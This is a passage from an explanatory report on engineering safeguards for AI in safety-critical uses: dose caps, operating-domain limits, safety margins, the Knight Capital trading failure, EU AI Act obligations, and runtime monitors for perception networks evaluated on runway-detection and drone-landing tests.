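The last row assumes that the hospital tests its remaining safeguards by giving them dangerous recommendations to catch. The adviser produces only 10 a year, so waiting for 3,000 real ones would take 300 years. Testers would have to construct the cases, and the less those cases resembled real errors, the less reliable the estimate would be.

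The cap achieves more here than a large improvement in the model would. Without the cap, a model that made a tenth as many dangerous recommendations would still need a 100,000-fold reduction.

The hospital must still meet its original, strict target for deaths, and if the cap fails, a lethal dose can get through again. If the other safeguards miss 1 dangerous recommendation in 1,000 and fail independently of the cap, the cap can fail only about once in 1,000 demands. But the cap just compares two numbers, so engineers can specify and test it thoroughly.

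The cap also has to suit the drug and the patient. A safe dose for an adult may kill a child, so the software needs the right age, weight and kidney function, and an error in the patient's record could make the cap ineffective. A maximum doesn't prevent doses that are too low, which can be just as dangerous with some antibiotics. For a drug that works only near its toxic level, a cap low enough to make every error minor might make the treatment useless. The hospital would then have to rely on catching errors, or show that the adviser removes more risk than it adds.

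To make that last argument, the hospital would need to know how many dangerous doses its clinicians choose without the AI. If they choose 30 a year and the AI adviser reduces that to 10, it may well be worth having. ALARP would still require the hospital to add a cap if one were cheap and effective.

### How different industries scale their demands

The EU's AI Act sets its requirements mainly by category. An AI system counts as high-risk if it appears on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment, or if it is part of certain regulated products. High-risk systems face broadly the same requirements, though Article 8 leaves some room to adjust them to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (Eduverse, *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*).

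The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and, unlike ALARP, includes no explicit comparison between risk reduction and cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's proportional safeguards effective as the technology changes.

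Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. These criteria are close to the nuclear regulators' two scales. Where appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to override it or stop it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare an AI system's accuracy and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to do this, but need not. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely when it meets an anomaly or leaves set boundaries. This approach suits a train, which can stop, better than an aircraft in flight.

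Other industries tie their demands more closely to the consequences of a failure:

| Rules | What makes them stricter | What the company then has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The use appears on a list or in a regulated product | A broadly fixed set of controls and documents |
| Aviation | A worse effect on the aircraft | A lower failure rate and more development evidence |
| EU medical devices | Greater harm to the patient from a wrong decision | More clinical evidence and outside scrutiny |
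| Banking | A larger exposure or a more complex model | More validation and, for some models, more capital |

EU medical-device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The uncapped dosing adviser would be in class III. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, so a control that made an effective drug useless would not satisfy the rule.

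Banks, unlike hospitals, can hold money against their models' mistakes. Under the international Basel rules, a bank can use its own model to estimate a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Over about 250 trading days, two or three larger losses would be normal. If there are five, supervisors increase the capital that the bank must hold. They raise it further with each additional one, and at ten they presume that the model is faulty.

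Capital protects the bank and its depositors, but it doesn't help someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejects. For models in general, supervisors rely more on validation. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks with approved internal models to sort all their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and to examine the higher tiers more closely.

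### What applies in December 2026

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not yet bind high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review places AI for credit assessment and critical infrastructure in the group with the 2027 deadline, and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

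Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same law changed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, no longer counts as a safety component. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters in cases like the turbine one, where the AI's purpose was to save on maintenance and a classification based on purpose alone would have missed its effect on the reactor.

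How the Act applies to a regulated product depends on the industry. For medical devices, the existing product assessment will include the Act's requirements, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate equally protective product rules, and must specify those cases by August 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on medical devices, would also change the Act's list of product laws.

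Articles 9, 14 and 15 will affect aircraft makers only indirectly. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, and existing certification continues to apply in the meantime. Machinery moved to a similar arrangement in July 2026, but there the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

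Companies preparing for these dates have few detailed standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Where a standard is missing, the company must do more to show that it complies.

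Functional safety, the field that uses integrity levels, has a similar gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. A more demanding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project. Part 1 is meant to set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

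Until such standards arrive, the CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest a workable approach for nuclear operators. An operator that wants an AI adviser in a control room can start with the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, identify where the AI does not fit them, and add safeguards for those gaps. The safeguards can include conventional systems, to which the existing standards apply in full.

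## Defining the limits within which an AI may operate

A cap on drug doses protects patients only if the hospital sets it at the right level. To choose such a limit, engineers need to know where the designers intended the AI to work, where it works well, and where the whole system is safe. A system can be well inside one of these boundaries and far outside another, though people often treat them as the same.

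### Four regions

Suppose a driverless cart carries parts around a factory and uses an AI to recognise obstacles in camera images. The two variables that matter are the light level (in lux) and the cart's speed (in metres per second).

- **The operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of conditions the supplier designed the AI for: 200 to 1,000 lux, at up to 2 m/s.
- **The effective region** is where tests have shown that the AI works well: 300 to 2,000 lux, at up to 2 m/s.
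- **The safe region** is where the cart cannot seriously hurt anyone. A bumper cuts the motor on contact, which makes any speed up to 1.5 m/s safe in any light.
- **The operational envelope** is the region of normal operation. The factory chooses 400 to 900 lux, at up to 1.2 m/s.

| Light and speed | In the ODD? | AI works well? | Safe? | In the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux, 1.0 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
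| 500 lux, 1.8 m/s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 250 lux, 1.0 m/s | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1,500 lux, 1.0 m/s | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 lux, 1.0 m/s | No | No | Yes | No |

At 1.8 m/s the AI's vision works well, but someone can step out from behind a shelf too late for the cart to stop. The supplier may have been planning for warehouses without people. At 20 lux the cart keeps bumping into boxes, which does no harm but makes the cart useless.

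Adelard recommends that the operational envelope lie inside both the safe region and the effective region. This can be difficult because the safe region comes from a hazard analysis of the site, while the effective region comes from the supplier's specifications and tests. If the supplier has not tested some of the conditions in the factory, nobody can tell whether the envelope lies inside the effective region. The cart can leave the envelope without causing an emergency. At 1.3 m/s it is still safe and its perception still works well, so it may be able to recover without intervention.

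The boundary of the effective region deserves the least trust, since an AI can fail on individual inputs well inside it. The AI's average performance also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the cart misses 1 obstacle in 100,000 in good light and 1 in 1,000 near the dim end of its range. If it meets 1% of its obstacles in dim light, it misses about 2 in 100,000 overall. If a night shift raises that share to 20%, it misses about 21 in 100,000, a tenfold increase even though the cart has stayed within its limits. Adelard therefore wants the description of an AI's operating environment to include how often different inputs occur, as well as their extremes.

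Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than changing the AI. The factory could install more lamps and a light meter. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs AI to perceive other traffic. They also describe keeping an AI-controlled aircraft inside a "geofence", a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving the geofence, and a conventional guidance system can take over the steering.

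### Limits on a few outside measurements

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "viability domain" for a region of operation in which a system stays safe. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can keep the reactor core safe by checking a few flows, temperatures, pressures and levels of nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what is happening inside the core. If any of these measurements reaches its limit, the system shuts the reactor down.

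A real viability domain is more complicated than a rectangle on a graph. According to *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012), a typical commercial reactor measures 20 to 30 physical parameters, and the right response to them depends on whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down.

This approach is attractive for AI because engineers can limit what a neural network does without understanding its weights. But they still have to know how the outside measurements relate to harm. Bloomfield and Wetherilt explain that reactor protection can be fairly simple because scientists understand the plant well enough to predict what might happen. Engineers use a detailed model to choose the protection system's limits, so the system doesn't need one while it runs. For the cart, engineers would need to know its braking distance and how hard it can hit someone,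 which they can calculate with ordinary mechanics.

Safe limits are harder to define for financial markets because economists disagree about what causes crashes. Some believe that the conditions before a crash look no different from those on any other day. If they are right, no set of measurements could define a safe region for the market as a whole.

### Safety margins

A system that acts only when it reaches the edge of the safe region acts too late, so US nuclear law separates the limit from the point at which protection starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a reactor's safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. Its automatic protection must be set to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the reactor does exceed one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the regulator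 agrees.

The gap between the safe limit and the point where the protection triggers is a safety margin, which has to cover measurement errors and the time the protection takes to work. For example, a speed limiter might cut a factory cart's motor at 1.2 m/s, which is 0.3 m/s below the safe limit. If the speed sensor can read 0.05 m/s too low, 0.25 m/s of that margin remains. A cart that gains 0.5 m/s every second would use that up in half a second, so the limiter has to work faster than that.

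This calculation uses the cart's maximum acceleration and makes no assumption about what the AI will do, because a small change in the camera image could make the AI switch from "stop" to "full speed" at once. If the motor could follow such a command almost instantly, the margin would give little protection, and the engineers would also have to limit the acceleration.

Wider margins cost money. Bloomfield and Wetherilt point out that unnecessary reactor shutdowns are expensive and carry their own safety risks, so designers should also set a target for how often they occur, such as once in ten years. As engineers came to understand nuclear plants better, they replaced simple limits with more complex, computer-based ones that allow more efficient operation, but require operators to trust the algorithms and data behind them.

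### The worst cases a limit must cover

Engineers also have to decide which events a system should withstand. In the nuclear industry, the design basis is the range of conditions and events that a plant must survive without exceeding its safety limits. It includes failures inside the plant, such as a broken pump, and external events such as earthquakes.

Engineers can't analyse every possible accident separately, so they group similar ones and analyse an extreme case from each group. They then record how the plant will respond. In an example from Bloomfield and Wetherilt, the plant loses part of its coolant flow. The primary protection system detects the low flow and drops control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. If that fails, a separate system stops the reaction by injecting boron.

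An event beyond the design basis can defeat these protections. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, it disabled the cooling and led to meltdowns. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, found that the plant's designers had considered tsunamis but had not protected it sufficiently against them. According to the International Business Times, the agency also reported that the operator, TEPCO, took no interim measures after estimates of the possible wave height rose, and that the Japanese regulator did not require it to act promptly.

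The Fukushima accident also exposed a weakness of relying on outside measurements. Operators lost much of their instrumentation and could tell little about the state of the plant, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the pro-nuclear group SONE. Instruments therefore have to survive events worse than those the plant's limits cover.

Engineers can easily identify some of the cart's worst cases. A heavier load or a wetter floor always lengthens the stopping distance, so they can test the heaviest load on the wettest floor. But the AI may misread an image of an ordinary box in good light, and no one can find the worst image by maximizing a variable. A cautious design basis would therefore allow for any command from the AI at any moment.

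Limits are even harder to define for general-purpose models, because their developers don't know where people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul deal with this by assuming hostile users and catastrophic consequences. But the commitments give no reason for choosing these cases, and studies that look at uses such as healthcare and law identify very different hazards.

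### When every possible output is safe

If an AI might give any command, the strongest protection is a limit that makes every possible command safe, such as a physical stop on a valve. The output format can also set this limit, as can conventional software that caps the output.

Defining limits for an AI works only if engineers know the full range of its outputs and every combination of outputs within that range is safe.

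The second condition is easy to miss. Suppose an AI controls a water heater by setting its power between 20 and 100 kilowatts and the flow between 0.5 and 2 kilograms per second. The water enters at 20°C and must stay below 60°C. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the temperature rise in degrees equals the power divided by the product of 4.2 and the flow.

| Power | Flow | Water temperature |
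|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 1 kg/s | 44°C |
| 50 kW | 0.5 kg/s | 44°C |
| 100 kW | 0.5 kg/s | 68°C |

In the first two rows, maximum power and minimum flow are each safe, but together they are dangerous. Capping the power at 80 kilowatts would solve the problem, because the water could then reach only 58°C. The engineer has to check only the highest allowed power with the lowest flow, because more power and less flow always make the water hotter. A system with ten settings, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations, and there is often no such shortcut. Adelard therefore expects the method to suit only simple outputs or physically constrained systems.

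The combinations also include sequences over time. Two settings may each be safe even though a sudden change from one to the other is not, as with the dose changes in sepsis treatment. A valve may also wear out from swinging back and forth within its permitted range.

A fixed cap makes the system less useful. At a flow of 2 kilograms per second, the full 100 kilowatts would heat the water only to 32°C, but the cap prevents the system from using that much power. A limit that varied with the flow would restore the lost power, but it would depend on a working flow sensor.

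A random number generator behind the same cap would be just as safe, so the operator also has to show that the AI does better than an ordinary thermostat, for example by saving energy. Narrower limits leave less room for that advantage, and if the safe range is almost a single setting, someone might as well set it by hand. Capping is most useful when the safe range is wide and some settings within it are much better than others.

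### Knight Capital's missing limits

In finance, a long series of individually acceptable outputs can ruin a company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers with direct access to the markets to check orders before sending them. The brokers' controls must reject orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates, and must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

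Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was subject to this rule. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician updating the router's eight servers missed one, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

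When the market opened, new orders activated the old function, and the server sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

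Knight had several limits, but none of them could stop the router:

| Control | Situation on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Price cap, 9.5% from the best market price | Did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | Not connected to any automatic stop |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Showed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy |
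| Firm-wide capital threshold that blocks orders | Missing |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Missing |
| Procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved | Missing |

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within a second. An automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. But the account also held other positions, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid interrupting normal trading.

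The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule by failing to put adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market and by not linking its capital thresholds to order entry. Knight's checks earlier in the process guarded against bad orders reaching the router, but not against a fault in the router itself, which was outside what nuclear engineers would call the design basis. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

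Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, head of its Market Abuse Unit, urged brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Some firms still have gaps like Knight's. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, lists firms that exclude certain order types from their price controls or set unreasonable capital thresholds.

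Unlike reactors, markets also react to the limits placed on them. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far, but Bloomfield and Wetherilt note that some critics think such a limit can act as a "magnet" and make prices more volatile. The evidence the two reviewed was inconclusive. This objection is weaker for limits inside one firm, which are mainly meant to contain that firm's own mistakes.

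### Where there is no gauge

Knight could have counted its orders and added up their value, but many AI systems have no equivalent measurement. In the factory, a light meter can measure brightness, but it can't detect whether glare is hiding an obstacle or whether the obstacle is unlike anything in the training data. Software meant to recognise unfamiliar images usually has to learn from data too, so it is hard to verify for the same reasons as the AI it checks.

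Engineers can sometimes rely on a cruder measurement. A self-driving car, for example, can carry a simple emergency braking system that detects obstructions without using AI or identifying them. But forward collisions are only part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. They suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while on a highway the car could use cameras to look further ahead and slow down earlier. Another component would have to recognise which micro-ODD the car was in, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it could conceivably do so without AI.

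Free text is harder to limit. Software can measure the length of an answer, but length has little to do with harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model suspected of racial bias, even though its data do not record race. A guard might itself need machine learning to infer people's race before it could check for bias.

A hospital could limit a medical chatbot to 50 messages that doctors have approved. This would make its output range fully known, which meets the first condition for capping but not the second. "Rest at home and drink plenty of fluids" is good advice for a cold but may be fatal for someone having a heart attack. Whether the message is safe depends on the patient's condition, which the chatbot might get wrong.

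One-way limits look more promising. The hospital could let an AI move patients up the queue for a doctor but never down. Yet each patient who moves up makes others wait longer, so the combined effect of many permitted changes could still be dangerous. The hospital would also need a maximum waiting time for every patient, and enough doctors to meet it. Conventional software can at least measure waiting time.

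Some complex outputs need no fixed boundary because people can test each one before using it. An AI might propose hundreds of designs for a component, and engineers could reject every design that fails in a conventional simulation. Adelard points out that such an AI can be useful even if it fails most of the time, as long as the tests reliably identify a good design. People can rarely test medical advice this way, because no simulation can establish how a particular patient will fare. The hospital can still limit the consequences, for example by not allowing the chatbot to cancel appointments.

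## Detecting when the AI has left its limits

Knight Capital's account limit failed because nothing connected it to the router. In an AI system, a monitor connects a limit to a response by checking the AI's inputs, internal signals or outputs while it runs. A monitor that detects when a neural network is wrong is much harder to build than one that reads a pressure or a speed.

### Three kinds of monitor

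Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway when landing. The network might fail because the aircraft is outside the conditions it was designed for, because the image is unlike the training data, or for no visible reason. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) matches a different monitor to each problem.

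A domain monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). It takes readings from other sensors, such as satellite positioning, and compares each one with a range engineers have specified. If an aircraft is banking too steeply, for example, the monitor rejects the image before the neural network processes it. Engineers can verify these rules as they would other conventional software.

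A distribution monitor checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Engineers choose a few measurable properties of an image, such as its brightness, and calculate them for every training image. They set cut-offs that exclude the most extreme values, perhaps the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects the image if any value falls beyond its cut-off.

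An error monitor looks for signs that the network has got this particular image wrong. It runs during or after the network's calculation, and it can use several kinds of evidence:

- internal signals that differ from those the network produced when it was right;
- a low confidence score;
- a high estimate of uncertainty, for example from disagreement between several networks or from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one;
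- outputs that make no sense together, such as a runway that jumps across the picture from one frame to the next.

Adelard sorts monitors by what they observe. Environment monitors check the operating conditions and inputs, health monitors check the AI's internal state, and behaviour monitors check its outputs.

| Monitor | What it compares | Adelard's category |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Operating conditions with written ranges | Environment |
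| Distribution | Inputs with the training data | Environment |
| Error, using internal signals or confidence | The network's state with its state when it is right | Health |
| Error, using outputs | Outputs with each other or with simple rules | Behaviour (roughly) |

The last match is approximate because Adelard's behaviour monitors keep outputs within bounds known to be safe, even if the outputs are wrong. For example, a drone's stall protection allows a pointless turn as long as the wing keeps its lift. An error monitor must detect wrong outputs, which is harder.

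In its guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls for designers to monitor a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Distribution monitors rely on the assumption that a network does well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a network can also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones.

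Networks can often handle inputs unlike their training data. One image classifier correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of the same images after researchers brightened them. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct outputs for every error it stopped. The classifier also got about 6% of the ordinary images wrong, and a perfect distribution monitor would let all of those errors through.

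Guérin and colleagues measured this second problem by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. They had built the image sets themselves, so they could reject exactly the unfamiliar images. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, and tested two networks on every pairing. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, while others were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network. Even with new kinds of object, which the networks could not label correctly, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, and it missed more when the images were altered.

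In use, a distribution monitor could miss a much higher share of errors, because the share depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar images wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect distribution monitor, which flags all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones, misses 600 of the 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 unfamiliar images for every 10,000 familiar ones, it misses 600 of 700 errors, or about 86%.

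Real detectors are also far from perfect. Many treat an input as unfamiliar if the model is uncertain about it, or if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither property is the same as being out of distribution, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 makes a model uncertain, so a detector that relies on uncertainty might flag it even though such digits are common in handwriting. The same detector could miss a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs, because the model might confidently label it a dog.

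Rejecting the smudged digit doesn't reduce safety, since the model may well be wrong about it. The fox is the dangerous case because the model gives no sign of trouble. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches, even one built to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Each time an AI produces an output, it is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts the output or rejects it. Three of the four combinations have names:

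| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Useful output | Availability cost |
| AI is wrong | Residual hazard | Safety gain |

In a test with *n* cases:

- Safety gain (SG) = number of wrong outputs rejected ÷ *n*
- Residual hazard (RH) = number of wrong outputs accepted ÷ *n*
- Availability cost (AC) = number of right outputs rejected ÷ *n*

Safety gain (SG) and residual hazard (RH) always add up to the AI's own error rate. The monitor doesn't make the AI more accurate, so it can only turn residual hazard into safety gain, and doing so usually reduces availability.

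These formulas treat every error as equally dangerous. The original definitions, from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, take account of consequences. Let *S* be a score for how safe events are after an output, and *M* a score for how much of its task the system completes. The three measures are then averages over all the situations in the ODD:

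- SG = average of *S*(AI with monitor) − *S*(AI alone)
- RH = average of *S*(perfect AI) − *S*(AI with monitor)
- AC = average of *M*(AI alone) − *M*(AI with monitor)

With these definitions, failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than failing to detect one in the road. The safety gain can also be negative, for example if a monitor makes a car brake sharply on a clear motorway and another car runs into it. The simple count would record this only as a loss of availability.

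Nobody can calculate the full version exactly, because it requires predicting everything that happens after each output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one practical approach, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. Guerin and colleagues warn that a result applies only to the model and operating conditions tested, so a supplier can't reuse a monitor's score for a different product.

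### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues applied the simple measures to the runway problem, using LARD, a public set of synthetic landing images. Their ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path. The cone extended from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limited the angle of descent and the tilt of the aircraft.

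Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images (7,868) were inside this cone, even though the dataset was made for runway detection. The researchers discarded the rest so that the network would not learn from conditions it was not meant for and the distribution monitor would not treat those conditions as normal. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have made the network look better than it was.

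The three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the cone. It could not check the weather, which the dataset did not record.
2. The distribution monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its shades are).
3. The error monitor compared the network's internal values for each detection with the values from correct detections in training. It rejected a detection if its values fell outside the ranges that those had covered.

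The main test used 2,212 images of 79 new runways. To count as correct, the network had to mark the runway's position closely and report no other runways. It failed on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images | Rejections that were justified |
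|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% | n/a |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 38% |
| Domain and error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% | 24% |

The three monitors together nearly halved the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they rejected 40.8% of the images (9.7% + 31.1%) to do so. Among the 59.2% they accepted, the error rate was 17.7% (10.5 ÷ 59.2), so a pilot who received an output could trust it only slightly more than without monitors.

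Discarding 40.8% of the images at random would have caught about 40.8% of the errors, while the monitors caught 48%. About 20% of the random rejections would have been justified, compared with 24% of the monitors'.

The error monitor did much better than chance, since 38% of its rejections were justified. The distribution monitor added almost nothing to the other two. It rejected another 13% of all images, but only about 18% of those rejections were justified, the same as the error rate among the images the other two had accepted.

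The domain monitor did little because the network worked almost as well outside the cone (about 22% error) as inside it (about 20%). The cone marked where the designers meant the network to work, and the network's performance did not drop sharply at the edge. About a fifth of the test images were outside the cone. On real flights that stay on the normal approach path, the monitor would reject far fewer images and so reduce availability less.

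Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their scheme, and better ones might not share these monitors' weaknesses. They conclude that the monitors still affect availability too much for safety-critical use.

### When the images are corrupted

The distribution monitor looks much better in a second test. Dario and colleagues corrupted every test image with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The results for the distribution monitor alone include these:

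| Corruption | Error rate without a monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Severe defocus blur | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 100% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 79% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19% |

In the first three rows, the monitor removed the hazard only by rejecting nearly every image. With mild noise, the network was still correct on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

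Such a high rejection rate can still be the right response to a broken camera. Dario and colleagues argue that it is acceptable because these corruptions are rare. That is convincing for sensor faults, but less so for fog, when a pilot might most want help finding the runway. However, the system's stated conditions excluded fog, so the designers had never promised that help.

In medium fog, the network's error rate on the images that the monitor accepted was 29%, slightly worse than the 26% without a monitor. The monitor sorted images by appearance, which had little to do with whether the network was right about them.

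The error monitor, which had done best on ordinary images, failed badly on noisy ones. With severe noise, the network got 82% of the images wrong, but the monitor rejected only 13% of them. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the internal values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the network detects no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

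### A flight test with mannequins

A domain monitor can be far more useful than the runway experiment suggests. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested one on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. An onboard neural network searched camera images for people on the landing pad, represented by mannequins, so that the drone could abort its landing if the network detected any.

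The ODD covered heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a geofenced part of an airfield. The monitor calculated the drone's height above the ground by subtracting the ground's elevation, taken from a map, from the drone's altitude, measured by satellite positioning. It then checked the height, speed, camera angle and position against the limits.

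The team made 12 flights and deliberately broke the limits on six of them, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

| | All labelled images | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of detections that were real mannequins | 74% | 96% |
| Recall: share of mannequins detected | 51% | 87% |

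The limits made a large difference because the flights went far beyond them, into conditions where the network performed badly. From 80 metres, for example, a person covers only a few pixels. In the runway test, the network's performance barely changed at the boundary. A domain monitor is most useful when its limits mark where performance drops and the system is likely to cross them.

Torens and colleagues do not report how many images the limits excluded, so the effect on availability is unknown. Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Several images of the same scene would give it more chances to find a person, but it might miss the same person each time for the same reason. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot.

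The lower height limit is a further problem for a real air taxi, which has to descend through the last 20 metres to land. The network could check the pad before the aircraft drops below the limit, but the aircraft would need another safeguard in case someone walked onto the pad afterwards.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the measure of edges fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A threshold between those values would have separated the taped images from the others. The team might have missed the fault if they had measured only the other three properties.

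### How far to rely on out-of-distribution detection

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. It recommends making the AI itself more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what would happen if an unfamiliar input got through. One of its reasons is that a distribution monitor depends on the same training data as the AI, including the gaps in that data. Some detection methods also require changes to the AI that can make it less accurate.

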